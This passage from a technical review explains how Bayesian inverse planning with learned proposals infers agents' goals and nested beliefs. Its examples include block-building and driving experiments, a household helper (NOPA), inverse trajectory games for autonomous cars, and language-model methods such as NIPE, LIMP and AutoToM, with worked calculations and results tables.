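The first test, Construction, uses a 20 by 20 grid with ten coloured blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, so there are 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. An agent picks up a block by stepping on it. Both agents see everything but don't know each other's goals, and the observer has to say whether Bob is helping or hindering. Alice is at level 0, Bob at level 1 and the observer at level 2.

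Because everyone can see the blocks and the moves, the weight of a goal for Alice reduces to the probability of her actions given that goal, divided by the network's proposal probability for it. The example below uses invented numbers and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, whereas Jha and colleagues use a breadth-first search.

Suppose Alice is carrying the yellow block and takes one step east. Bob is some way east of her, carrying the teal block. The blue block is north-east of her and the red block is due north. The level-1 network proposes three goals that all need the yellow block, so her earlier walk to fetch it was equally likely under each.

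| Alice's goal | Probability of her step | Proposal probability | Weight | Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow next to teal | 0.711 | 0.20 | 3.56 | 0.52 |
| Yellow next to blue | 0.440 | 0.15 | 2.94 | 0.43 |
| Yellow next to red | 0.096 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Stepping east is the only good move if she wants teal, one of two good moves if she wants blue, and a wasted step if she wants red. The network favoured red, and the weights correct for that. The result is still noisy because each goal was sampled exactly once. The likelihoods alone would give 0.57 for teal, 0.35 for blue and 0.08 for red.

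Bob now steps west, towards Alice. If she wants teal, this brings the block closer to her, and any other move would add two steps to the job. Assume that if she wants blue or red, it doesn't matter where Bob takes the teal block. A helper with the beliefs in the table expects to lose 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 by not going west, so the Boltzmann rule gives his step a probability of 0.49. A hinderer expects to lose the same amount by going west, so the probability is 0.11. If helping and hindering were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Bob is helping is 0.82.

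The answer depends on what the observer thinks Bob believes:

| Bob's belief that Alice wants teal | Probability of his step if helping | If hindering | Posterior that he is helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no draw included teal) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.31 (the network's proposals without weights) | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.52 (with weights) | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 1 (Bob is certain) | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

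A poor guess about Alice weakens the conclusion about Bob but doesn't necessarily reverse it. The calculation scored six of the 90 hypotheses, pairing each of three goals for Alice with each of two for Bob.

After the next move, the observer discards these particles and draws new goals from the network, using the whole history. In Construction, this worked better than a particle filter because the observer could replace poor early guesses. When Alice sets off, she could want any of the 45 goals, nine of which involve the yellow block. An observer who drew three goals at random then would have none with yellow in about half of runs. Once she has picked up the yellow block, the network can concentrate on those nine. The drawback is that computation grows with the square of the episode's length, as it can in the word-stacking algorithm.

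### Six particles out of ninety

Jha and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated episodes of Construction, comparing it with exact inference over all 90 hypotheses and with two baselines. The first baseline was ToMnet, a network by Rabinowitz and colleagues that predicts without a planner. Jha and colleagues trained it to output Bob's goal. The second was their own method with a uniform proposal in place of the network's. Both versions of the method score hypotheses in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the network's proposals.

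With six particles, the hybrid was about as accurate as exact inference, while the uniform proposal was much less accurate with the same number. ToMnet's accuracy rose more slowly as it saw more of each episode, and levelled off lower. Using more than six particles didn't improve the hybrid's accuracy much, but it brought the hybrid's probabilities closer to the exact ones, as measured by KL divergence.

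The level-1 network alone identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time. At that rate, three draws include the true goal in about 43% of cases, compared with about 7% for uniform draws. The hybrid could still do well when it missed the true goal because it is scored only on whether it correctly judges Bob to be helping or hindering. If Alice wants yellow next to teal and the observer has sampled red next to teal, a Bob who carries the teal block away from her looks like a hinderer under either goal.

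Jha and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it is better than a uniform proposal. This understates how good their network was, since its 17% accuracy is nearly eight times the 2.2% that random guessing would achieve. Being better than uniform on average also isn't enough, because a network could do well on common goals and almost never propose a rare one.

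### Three cars at an intersection

In the second experiment, Driving, three cars approach an intersection. Each driver wants to go straight on, turn left or turn right, and can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or honk. Buildings and other cars block the drivers' views. The observer has to predict each car's next action. A driver who infers that another hasn't seen a nearby car should honk, so predicting a honk requires inferring what one driver thinks another believes.

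| | Construction | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer predicts | Whether Bob is helping or hindering | A car's next action |
| What the observer infers | Goals | Goals, and beliefs about the other cars |
| Hypotheses for exact inference | 90 | 72 |
| Particles for comparable accuracy | 6 (6.7%) | 9 (12.5%) |
| Test episodes | 100 | 100, plus 100 in each of two harder conditions |

The hybrid also did much better than both baselines here. ToMnet's accuracy fell sharply during each episode because the cars got closer together and their drivers had to consider each other more. It never correctly predicted a honk. In one episode, the hybrid inferred that the green car wanted to turn left and that its driver thought the red car was going straight and hadn't seen green. It correctly predicted that green would honk.

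Jha and colleagues also tested the trained networks under conditions absent from their training. Some episodes had four cars, and in others one of the three drivers ignored the other two. The hybrid stayed well ahead of the baselines in both. The extra car may have been easy to accommodate because the belief representation already has room for two cars in each of eight lanes.

For the inattentive driver, the hybrid's accuracy dipped slightly with 18 particles, a quarter of the hypotheses, even though its KL divergence from exact inference fell. Jha and colleagues explain that considering more hypotheses made the method less confident. Another possible reason is that exact inference assumes attentive drivers, so approximating it more closely doesn't always improve accuracy.

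### Agents that fit the model

In Construction, Jha and colleagues generated the test behaviour with the same kind of planner that the hybrid uses for scoring, and with exact inference at every level. The simulated agents therefore behave as the observer assumes, an advantage SIMPLE also had on the PHASE animations. Only the inattentive driver clearly breaks the assumptions, and it is careless in one fixed way. The experiments include no human drivers, human builders or human judgments.

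In 2022, Tejwani and colleagues proposed the Social MDP, a related framework for agents who reason recursively about each other's reward functions. The project's web page, *Social MDP*, reports that 12 people judged 196 videos of robots that reasoned at level 1 or level 2. The model's estimates of the robots' social goals correlated with people's at 0.83, against 0.76 for an inverse planning baseline. For physical goals, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.64. With only 12 judges, the size of these gains is uncertain. The study also tests whether the model's judgments resemble people's, not whether learned proposals can speed up the model.

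Jha and colleagues tested the method only up to level 2. They argue that it would extend to higher levels, which is plausible, but errors might accumulate. Each network trains on agents who use the lower-level networks, so a bias at level 1 would affect the simulated behaviour that level 2 learns from. The importance weights would correct only part of this, because the planner that scores the hypotheses also relies on sampled beliefs from lower levels.

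Construction is also simpler than it sounds because Alice is at level 0, so she never notices that Bob is getting in her way and never pretends to want a different block. If Alice modelled Bob, she might mislead him on purpose, and the observer would need another level of reasoning to recognise it. Jha and colleagues suggest training a network to infer how many levels a situation requires, but leave this to future work.

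Both problems are small enough to allow comparison with exact inference. The results show that a few good proposals can replace 72 or 90 hypotheses, but not how many proposals would be needed with thousands of goals per agent, where the savings would matter most. Small losses in accuracy are also hard to detect with 100 episodes. If a method is right in 80% of episodes, the standard error is four percentage points, so a method described as "comparable to exact inference" could be a few points less accurate.

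## Can a machine use these inferences while it acts?

The observers in the Construction and Driving experiments only had to give an answer. A home robot or a self-driving car has to act on its answer, and the person it is watching keeps moving while it computes. If the answer is wrong, the robot can take plates to the wrong room or the car can pull out in front of someone.

### Twenty guesses about a chore

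In *NOPA* (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance), Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated homes. In each episode, a main agent does a chore, and the helper has to speed it up without knowing what the chore is. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as two plates and two forks on the kitchen table. There are 12 possible goals for setting the table, 315 each for loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge, 18 for preparing a meal and one for fetching snacks. The total of 661 is about seven times the number of hypotheses in Construction.

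A neural network proposes the goals. Its input is the change in the home since the start, expressed as a count for each of 136 kinds of fact. Puig and colleagues left out the sequence of events because they trained the network on episodes in which the main agent works alone. Once a helper joins in, events happen in a different order from anything in training, but the change since the start is still a meaningful input.

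The helper then uses a planner to check the proposals:

1. It draws 20 goals from the network.
2. For each goal, the planner predicts the main agent's next 15 steps. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions in simulation, and a limit on the number of simulations makes the predicted agent less than perfectly rational.
3. After each real action, the helper discards every goal whose predicted plan doesn't contain that action.
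4. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, it draws 20 new ones from the network.

In one test episode, the main agent is setting the kitchen table for three. When the main agent walks towards the dishwasher at step 2, the helper drops goals that involve apples and salmon, which are elsewhere. At step 8 the main agent picks up a fork, so the helper infers that at least one person is going to eat and goes to get a plate. At step 10 the main agent heads for the kitchen table, and the helper infers that this is the table to set.

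Step 3 in the list is a cruder test than the importance weights in the work of Zhi-Xuan and Jha. It keeps or drops each goal without correcting for how often the network proposed it. Suppose the network proposes 15 dishwasher goals and five table goals. If the main agent then picks up a fork, which fits all 20 plans, the ratio stays at three to one even if people in this home set the table far more often. Only an action that fits just one kind of goal changes the ratio. If the network's output were the correct posterior for everything seen so far, this filter would update it correctly. Otherwise the network's bias remains until the main agent's next actions remove it.

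The helper also doesn't replace discarded goals until none of the 20 remain or the 15 steps are over. If only one goal remains, the helper treats everything in it as certain.

### Helping before the goal is certain

The helper chooses between subgoals, such as "plate on the kitchen table" or "plate in the main agent's hand". It takes them from the surviving goals and from the states that the main agent would pass through on the way. With the weights that Puig and colleagues used, the value of a subgoal e is

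V(e) = p(e) · max(L_main − L_helper, 0) − L_helper − 5 · (extra change to the home)

Here p(e) is the share of surviving goals that include e, and L_main and L_helper are the numbers of steps that the main agent and the helper would need to achieve it. The last term counts how much further the home would be from its initial state. It gives the helper a reason to put back objects that turn out to be unnecessary.

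Suppose every surviving goal requires a plate, but half require it on the kitchen table and half on the coffee table. The main agent would be holding the plate after 13 steps and would put it down after 15. The helper could put it on either table, or hand it over, in three steps. If moving one object counts as one unit of change, the values are as follows.

| Helper's option | p(e) | Value |
|---|---|---|
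| Put the plate on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 0.5 × 12 − 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Hand the plate to the main agent | 1 | 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 |
| Wait | – | 0 |
| Put the plate on the kitchen table, once that location is certain | 1 | 12 − 3 − 5 = 4 |

The helper hands over the plate, which is useful wherever the plate belongs. The handover follows from counting intermediate states as subgoals, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

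The formula lets the helper act on weaker evidence when a subgoal is further in the future. If a subgoal appears in a proposed goal but in none of the predicted 15-step plans, the helper assumes that the main agent would take 100 steps to reach it. If the helper could reach it in ten steps, the subgoal's value is 90p − 15, which is positive if at least four of the 20 goals include it.

### Steps saved with simulated and real people

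Puig and colleagues tested the helper on 100 episodes in two apartments that the network had never seen. Speedup is the number of steps that the main agent needs alone, divided by the number with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the true goal reached 1.29, so a chore of 100 steps would take about 44. The paper shows the other speedups as bars in a chart. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that didn't know the goal, and the comparisons show where its advantage came from:

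- **Using one goal.** A helper that always acted on the network's most probable goal did worse. The gap was larger when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, because its top guess was wrong more often.
- **Removing the planner's filter.** Without it, speedup fell significantly and the inferred goals became accurate much later in the episode.
- **Removing the network.** With random proposals in place of the network's, the inferred goals were much less accurate.
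- **Avoiding inference.** Another helper sampled goals at random and pursued whichever subgoal was most common among them, whatever the main agent did. It saved few steps.

Returning unneeded objects made little difference to speed, but without it the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

In these tests the main agent used the same built-in planner that NOPA uses for its predictions, so the model matched the behaviour, as it did for SIMPLE and for Jha and colleagues. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, Puig and colleagues' work also included a test with real people. Ten people who had never used the system controlled the main agent in ten of the test chores, for a total of 40 trials. They worked alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated agent, and NOPA's speedup didn't differ significantly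 between real people and the simulated agent (p = 0.40).

With ten chores, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The people also steered a character through a simulated apartment where the helper could see everything. Speedup is measured in steps, not seconds, so the helper's thinking time doesn't lower it.

*Smart Help* (2024), a later household system, estimates what a person can do as well as what they want, and learns its helping policy through interaction instead of computing the value of each subgoal. The household assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, a later paper by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, uses ambiguous instructions as further evidence about the goal.

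### What does the other driver want?

NOPA predicts the main agent's plan as if the helper weren't there. That is reasonable for someone fetching forks, but it fails at an intersection, where each driver's best move depends on what the other does. Researchers in robotics often model such situations as games. In one driving model, each driver i has a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

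cost to i = Σ [(distance to i's goal)² + 0.1 · (size of i's control)² + 400 · max(0, d_min − distance to the other car)³]

The sum runs over the next 15 time steps. The control is the driver's acceleration and steering, and the last term penalises getting closer than d_min. Everything in the formula is fixed except the other driver's goal, a point on the road whose two unknown coordinates are the objective parameters, θ. In other models, θ is a preferred speed and lane.

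Given θ, a game solver finds a Nash equilibrium, which here is a pair of trajectories. Solving an inverse game means inferring θ from observed trajectories. This is inverse planning with an equilibrium in place of a single agent's plan.

A small example shows why the equilibrium matters. A robot car and a human driver travel side by side. The robot prefers 20 metres per second, the human prefers θ, and both dislike a difference in speed:

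cost to robot = (x − 20)² + (x − y)²
cost to human = (y − θ)² + (y − x)²

The robot's best speed x is halfway between 20 and the human's speed y. The human's best speed is halfway between x and θ, the speed the human wants to drive at. The robot observes that it is driving at 22 and the human at 24. Since 24 must be halfway between θ and 22, θ is 26, and the human is slowing down because of the robot. If the robot ignored the interaction, it would conclude that the human wants to drive at 24.

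Real driving games have no such shortcut, so the solver has to search for θ. It would help to know how the equilibrium changes when θ changes a little. Write the equilibrium conditions as F(z, θ) = 0, where z contains all the drivers' decisions. If θ changes, z has to change in a way that keeps F at zero, and therefore

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

In the example, each extra unit of θ raises the human's equilibrium speed by 2/3. A first guess of θ = 20 predicts that both cars drive at 20. The human's observed speed is 4 higher, so the guess must rise by 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6, which gives 26. One step is enough here because the game is linear. In a nonlinear game, the algorithm takes many small steps and solves the game again after each one.

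### Starting the search with a network

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, used this derivative in a planner for robots. At every time step, the robot updates its estimate of θ up to 30 times, moving it towards the value that best fits the other agents' recent movements. It then solves the game with that estimate and carries out the first action of its own plan.

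They tested it on a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a busy road, without knowing the other drivers' preferred speeds and lanes. These are the results of 100 simulated trials with seven cars:

| Planner | Trials with a collision | Error in θ | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable game solver | 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Earlier inverse-game method, without hard limits such as collision constraints | 7 | 1.93 | 0.63 |
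| Game solver that takes each car's initial lane and speed as its preference | 8 | 2.44 | 0.03 |
| No game: the others keep their current speed | 43 | – | 0.03 |

Each planning step covers 0.1 seconds, so 0.68 seconds is too slow. The method ran in real time only with three cars, at 0.08 seconds per plan.

Liu and colleagues added a neural network that takes the recent movements and outputs a guess for θ, and the search starts from that guess. To train the network, they ran its guesses through the game solver, compared the resulting trajectories with the observed ones, and used the derivative to pass the error back. This requires no examples labelled with the drivers' true preferences. In the seven-car scenario, the network cut computation time by more than 60% with only a marginal loss in performance, but each plan still took up to 0.27 seconds.

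A small, real wheeled robot followed another robot, and then a walking person, without knowing where either was going. Planning took 0.035 seconds on average. The setup was a two-player game with a simple model of movement, and the paper demonstrates the method on it but doesn't measure accuracy.

This system checks the network's guess at run time, because each step of the search compares a candidate θ with the observed behaviour. But it keeps only one candidate and returns the single best-fitting value, without using a prior or computing a posterior. A single value is a poor summary when the behaviour fits several goals equally well, as it did before the woman in the corridor reached the junction.

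### Moving the game solver into training

Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, aim to infer a full posterior over θ. Earlier Bayesian methods scored candidate values of θ at run time, for instance with a particle filter, which required solving a game for each particle. Liu and colleagues avoid solving games at run time by using the solver only while training the network.

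Their system is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. During training, it works as follows:

1. The encoder takes 15 time steps of the cars' positions and orientations, and outputs a normal distribution over 16 hidden numbers, z.
2. The system draws a z, and the decoder network turns it into θ, the other driver's goal.
3. The game solver turns θ into trajectories.
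4. The loss rewards trajectories that match the observed ones and penalises the encoder for straying from a standard normal distribution.

The decoder's output becomes a trajectory only by passing through the game solver, so the decoder has to output numbers that work as a goal in the cost function. An ordinary autoencoder could decode z directly into a trajectory, with no need for meaningful intermediate values. Training also produces a prior over goals, since decoding random values of z gives the goals that were common in the data.

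After training, the system needs only the encoder and the decoder. It draws 1,000 samples of θ in about 7 milliseconds without solving a game. Training took 14 hours on 34,600 short sequences from 560 simulated encounters.

The main test was an intersection where the other driver was equally likely to go straight or turn left across the robot's path. Liu and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials with each planner. The table shows how often the cars collided, which the paper defines as coming closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal.

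| How the robot plans | Other car turns left and arrives first | Other car turns left, robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| For the most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| For the best-fitting goal, searching from a random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| For the best-fitting goal, searching from a draw from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
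| For one draw from the learned prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials. If that is the number of trials, the top two rows differ by one collision, while the best-fitting estimates led to 21 or 22 collisions and ignoring the evidence led to 23. Searching for the best fit hardly helped, because a wide range of goals explains the other car's movements equally well until it reaches the intersection. The search typically settled on a goal straight ahead, and the robot had committed to crossing by the time the other car turned.

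The robot that planned for the whole posterior grouped the samples into two clusters and minimised its average cost over both. It was sometimes slower than necessary when the other car went straight on. NOPA's helper makes the same trade-off when it hands over a plate instead of guessing which table it goes on.

A simpler experiment shows that the posterior stays wide when it should. Two cars drive in a single lane, and the system infers the rear driver's preferred speed. If the road ahead is clear enough, the posterior is narrow and correct. If the front car holds the rear one back, nobody can tell what the rear driver's preferred speed is, and the posterior stays close to the prior.

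These are strong results for the case in which the model is right. The drivers were all simulated, and they were solving the same kind of game that the decoder contains. The goals in the tests also came from the same distribution as the goals in training.

### What rescoring would take

NOPA tests every guess against a plan while the person is moving. The 2024 method uses its explicit model to train the network and to choose the robot's actions, but never to check the network's samples of θ. If the encoder makes a mistake, the robot plans for the wrong set of goals.

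The training loss gives some reason to worry that the encoder will miss a likely goal. The loss averages over the encoder's own samples, so it minimises KL(q ‖ P), the reverse of the direction used in inference compilation. As the comparison of a broad and a narrow network showed, the reverse direction gives little penalty to a network that covers only one of two likely goals. At the intersection, though, the posterior included both left and straight on until the other car's movements made its goal clear.

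The 2024 system already has everything it would need to compute importance weights, which would be

w(z) = p(z) · P(observed trajectory | game solution for z) / q(z | observed trajectory)

Both distributions over z are Gaussian and easy to evaluate, so the only heavy computation is solving one game per sample. In the 2022 merging experiment with three cars, a search took 11 steps on average and 0.08 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds per step. At that rate, scoring 1,000 samples one after another would take seven seconds, a thousand times as long as drawing them. Scoring ten would fit into a planning step of 0.1 seconds, though Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

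*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to camera images, again without solving games to infer θ. A car that has just come into view has no history of movement, but what it looks like may help predict its route. In one test in a realistic driving simulator, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. In another, trucks couldn't turn left because of a height limit.

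With images, the robot recognised these cases at once and steered less. Safety hardly changed. In the truck experiment, the collision rate when a car turned left was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without, which fits one collision with images and three without, in 173 trials each.

Images also bring a new kind of error. The system learned that trucks never turn left at this intersection, but they may turn left at the next one. Importance weights wouldn't remove this error, because it is part of the learned model.

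A household successor to NOPA has moved in the same direction. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model that can also take images to list several goals with a probability q for each. During training, the reward for a list is

R = Σ q · log[P(actions | goal) · P(goal)] − Σ q · log q

In the four-goal example, the prior times the likelihood was 0.1 for goal A and 0.025 for goal B. If the model lists only these two, R reaches its maximum of −2.08 when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the correct posterior between the two. Putting everything on A gives −2.30. Adding C and D to the list raises the maximum to −2.04. The reward is therefore higher for lists that include the goals that best explain the actions, with accurate probabilities, and computing it requires no labels. R is the same reverse divergence in another form, so leaving out an unlikely goal lowers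 it only slightly.

After training, the model answers in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Construction and on the household tasks of Puig and colleagues, and report that it was faster and more accurate than methods that run explicit inference at test time. During training, a planner supplied the likelihoods for Construction, but a language model estimated them for the household tasks, so no planner checked what the household goals implied, even in training.

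| System | What the network produces | What checks the guesses at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues | 20 goals | A planner keeps or discards each goal |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | One starting value for θ | A game solver adjusts it to fit the behaviour |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 samples of θ | Nothing |
| Jain and colleagues | 1,000 samples of θ, partly from images | Nothing |
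| Zhang and colleagues | A list of goals with probabilities | Nothing |

### Wrong guesses about each other, and moves that test them

All the driving games above assume that the other drivers know what the robot wants. But when two cars both try to change lanes, each driver may be wrong about the other's intention. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) therefore infers four sets of parameters for two drivers, covering what each driver wants and what each thinks the other wants. This is the continuous counterpart of the nested driving experiment by Jha and colleagues.

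In its lane-change example, the two cars first block each other and later get past. The algorithm starts from an initial guess and takes up to 40 steps through a differentiable game solver. A trained network could supply that initial guess, as one did in the 2022 merging experiment.

The robot can also choose actions that reveal more about another agent's goal. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) considers a leader who moves first and a follower who responds. The leader has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower's objective, and picks the movements for which the hypotheses predict the most different responses. A driver does something similar when edging forward to see whether another car will yield.

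In simulations with small wheeled robots, movements chosen to test hypotheses about the follower's objective identified it faster than random movements did, though random movement is a weak baseline. At a real intersection, the test movements would also have to be safe for the other driver under every hypothesis considered.

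## What changes when a language model proposes the hypotheses?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the set of possible goals in advance. Construction had 45 pairs of blocks, the simulated homes had 661 chores, and the letter statistics in Block Words could propose only words. A language model can propose goals that nobody listed, and it can take in a description of the situation in ordinary English. Its proposals still need a scorer, which in the systems below is a planner, the language model itself, or an executable program, though one system drops the scorer after training.

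### A translator in front of a planner

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, gave the language model the smallest role. People read 18 short texts about a game show, in which Alice walks through an obstacle course towards a gold, silver or bronze trophy. Each text gives part of the layout, sometimes a rule about which keys open which doors, and a few of Alice's actions. Readers rated how likely each trophy was to be her goal. NIPE handles the same text as follows:

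1. GPT-3.5 sees two or three worked examples and turns each sentence into code. "The bronze trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition on the map, and a rule about keys becomes a definition of the action "unlock".
2. The system rejects code that fails its checks, and draws a concrete map that meets the conditions.
3. A search algorithm finds the cost of the cheapest route to each trophy.
4. The Boltzmann rule turns those costs into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with a prior that is proportional to 1/cost, so nearer trophies start out more probable.

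In one of the texts, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver one three steps south and the bronze one five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. With β = 1, and a pick-up that takes one step and ends the game, the calculation runs like this:

| Trophy | Prior | After three steps south | After four steps south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.44 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Silver | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
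| Bronze | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy, which would be wasted movement if she wanted it. Readers and NIPE both favoured bronze, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured silver when Ying and colleagues asked them to rate the trophies directly.

Across all the texts, NIPE's posteriors correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93, against 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 (both March 2023 versions). The language models did worst when each key opened only doors of a different colour. GPT-4's correlation there was close to zero and GPT-3.5's was negative, as if keys opened doors of their own colour. Yet GPT-3.5 could translate the different-colour rule into code. The comparison slightly favours NIPE, because its translator was given examples from the same game and the models that rated the trophies directly were not.

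The planner can't correct a bad translation. Ying and colleagues used one translation and one map per text because pilot runs varied little. If the language model reversed a key rule in that translation, the planner would compute the exact posterior for the wrong game. The goals also still come from a fixed list of three. Here, the language model adds the ability to set up a new world from a paragraph of text.

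### What does Sarah think David wants?

A planner needs a precise model of every possible action, which is hard to write for two people who move things around a home and talk to each other. In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) let a language model estimate the likelihoods as well. They tested their method, language model-based inverse multi-agent planning (LIMP), on a benchmark of 225 interactions between two simulated people, with 900 multiple-choice questions. A third of the questions are about what one person believes about the other's goal.

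Each interaction combines a video of about 36 seconds with a short text, which contains either a conversation or the part of the event that the video leaves out. The simulated people see only part of the home, don't know each other's goals, and can be wrong about where things are. When one of them asks where the beer is, a helper says where she believes it is, and a hinderer says something that contradicts her own belief. A hinderer with a false belief can therefore accidentally send someone to the right place.

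Three unknowns are hard to separate: what a person believes about the home, whether she means to help or hinder, and what she thinks the other person wants. Shi and colleagues separate them by stating some and asking about another. For example, John asks Mary where the beer is, she says it's on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The question assumes Mary was trying to hinder him and asks where she is least likely to have believed the beer was. The answer is the coffee table, because someone trying to hinder him wouldn't have named the place where she believed it was.

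In questions about beliefs about goals, each option pairs a belief with an intention. In one question, David puts a book on the bedroom desk and Sarah later moves it to the coffee table. The likelihoods below are invented to show how the question works.

| Sarah thinks David wants the book on | Sarah is | Probability that she moves it to the coffee table | Posterior among the three options | Posterior if all four were options |
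|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee table | Helping | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| The coffee table | Hindering | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| The desk | Helping | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| The desk | Hindering | 0.60 | not offered | 0.46 |

The question has a clear answer because it leaves out the fourth row. Someone watching Sarah in a real home would also have to consider that row, and might well prefer it, since David put the book on the desk himself.

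LIMP answers a question in five steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles video, lists the actions and words in the video, and GPT-4o does the same for the text.
2. GPT-4o merges the two lists and fills gaps. If the video list contains only "grabs some object" and the text is about juice, the object becomes juice. This raised the accuracy of the recognised actions from 54.4% to 86.6%.
3. GPT-4o works out where things must have been at the start. A carrot that someone takes out of the fridge was in the fridge.
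4. For each answer option, GPT-4o writes a hypothesis H with three parts: the person's belief about the home, her intention towards the other person, and her belief about the other person's goal.
5. GPT-4o estimates how probable each of her actions and remarks is under each hypothesis, and LIMP multiplies the results.

In symbols,

P(H | everything observed) ∝ P(H) · Π P(action at t | past, H) · P(words at t | past, H)

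The product runs over the time steps, and "past" means the initial state and everything both people have done and said. The probabilities come from the log probabilities GPT-4o assigns to completions of a prompt.

Inverse planning works forwards from a mental state to behaviour, and Shi and colleagues argue that language models are much better in this direction than in the reverse. A model that fails to detect a lie can still produce one when the prompt contains the speaker's belief and her wish to mislead.

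These are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 33. BIP-ALM is an earlier method by Jin and colleagues that combines a language model with inverse planning for one person at a time.

| | Belief about the home | Help or hinder | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
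| Llava 1.6 34B alone | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

LIMP's advantage is largest in the two social categories. An open model, Llava, matched it on beliefs about the home but did worse than guessing on beliefs about goals. Recognizing actions more accurately wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o reached only 53.2% even when it received the true actions. LIMP without the inverse planning step got 55.3%. Many of the plain models' errors involve counting any answer to a question as help, even one that sends someone to an empty fridge.

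LIMP models nested reasoning less fully than its results might suggest. In Construction, the observer worked out what Bob believed about Alice by running Bob's inference. LIMP treats Sarah's belief about David as a free part of the hypothesis, and no factor in the formula depends on whether she could have formed that belief from what she saw. It also never represents what she thinks David believes. Instead, the prompt contains the whole history, which takes a lot of computation for long events, and the reasoning stops at two levels.

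LIMP doesn't search for hypotheses either. As the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, its hypotheses come from the questions and answer options, and the tests of LIMP and BIP-ALM are all multiple choice. An assistant in a kitchen would have to come up with its own hypotheses, because it gets no list of options.

### Choosing which mental states to model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had the language model propose the hypotheses without an answer list, and also decide which mental states to model in the first place. AutoToM starts with a small model of the last moment in the story, and enlarges it only if the answer is uncertain:

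1. A language model extracts a timeline of states, actions and remarks.
2. It picks the variables that seem necessary, such as a goal, a belief or a belief about another person's goal.
3. It writes a few possible values for each variable, and drops values that have a very low probability given the rest.
4. It estimates each probability in the model, for example that of an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM multiplies these and sums over the variables that the question doesn't ask about.
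5. AutoToM computes a utility, and either stops or adds a variable or an earlier moment.

The utility of a model M is

U = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables in M)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. AutoToM stops when U reaches −0.693.

In one story, a florist named Kavya picks out fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then arranges the bouquet. The question is whether she thinks the roses are fresh. A model with only her observation and belief assigns this a probability of 0.50, so U is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733 and AutoToM extends the model. Adding her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet raises the probability to 0.97 and U to −0.195, and AutoToM stops.

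The rule favors certain answers whether or not they are correct. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, it accepts any answer with a probability of about 0.67 or more. If the language model's first likelihoods strongly favor a wrong answer, AutoToM accepts it and stops searching.

The tests used GPT-4o, in its version of August 2024, both alone and inside AutoToM. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

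| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where characters think an object is | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in short stories | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | One person's beliefs and goals at home | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | Two people's beliefs, intentions and beliefs about goals | 63.6 | 81.4 |
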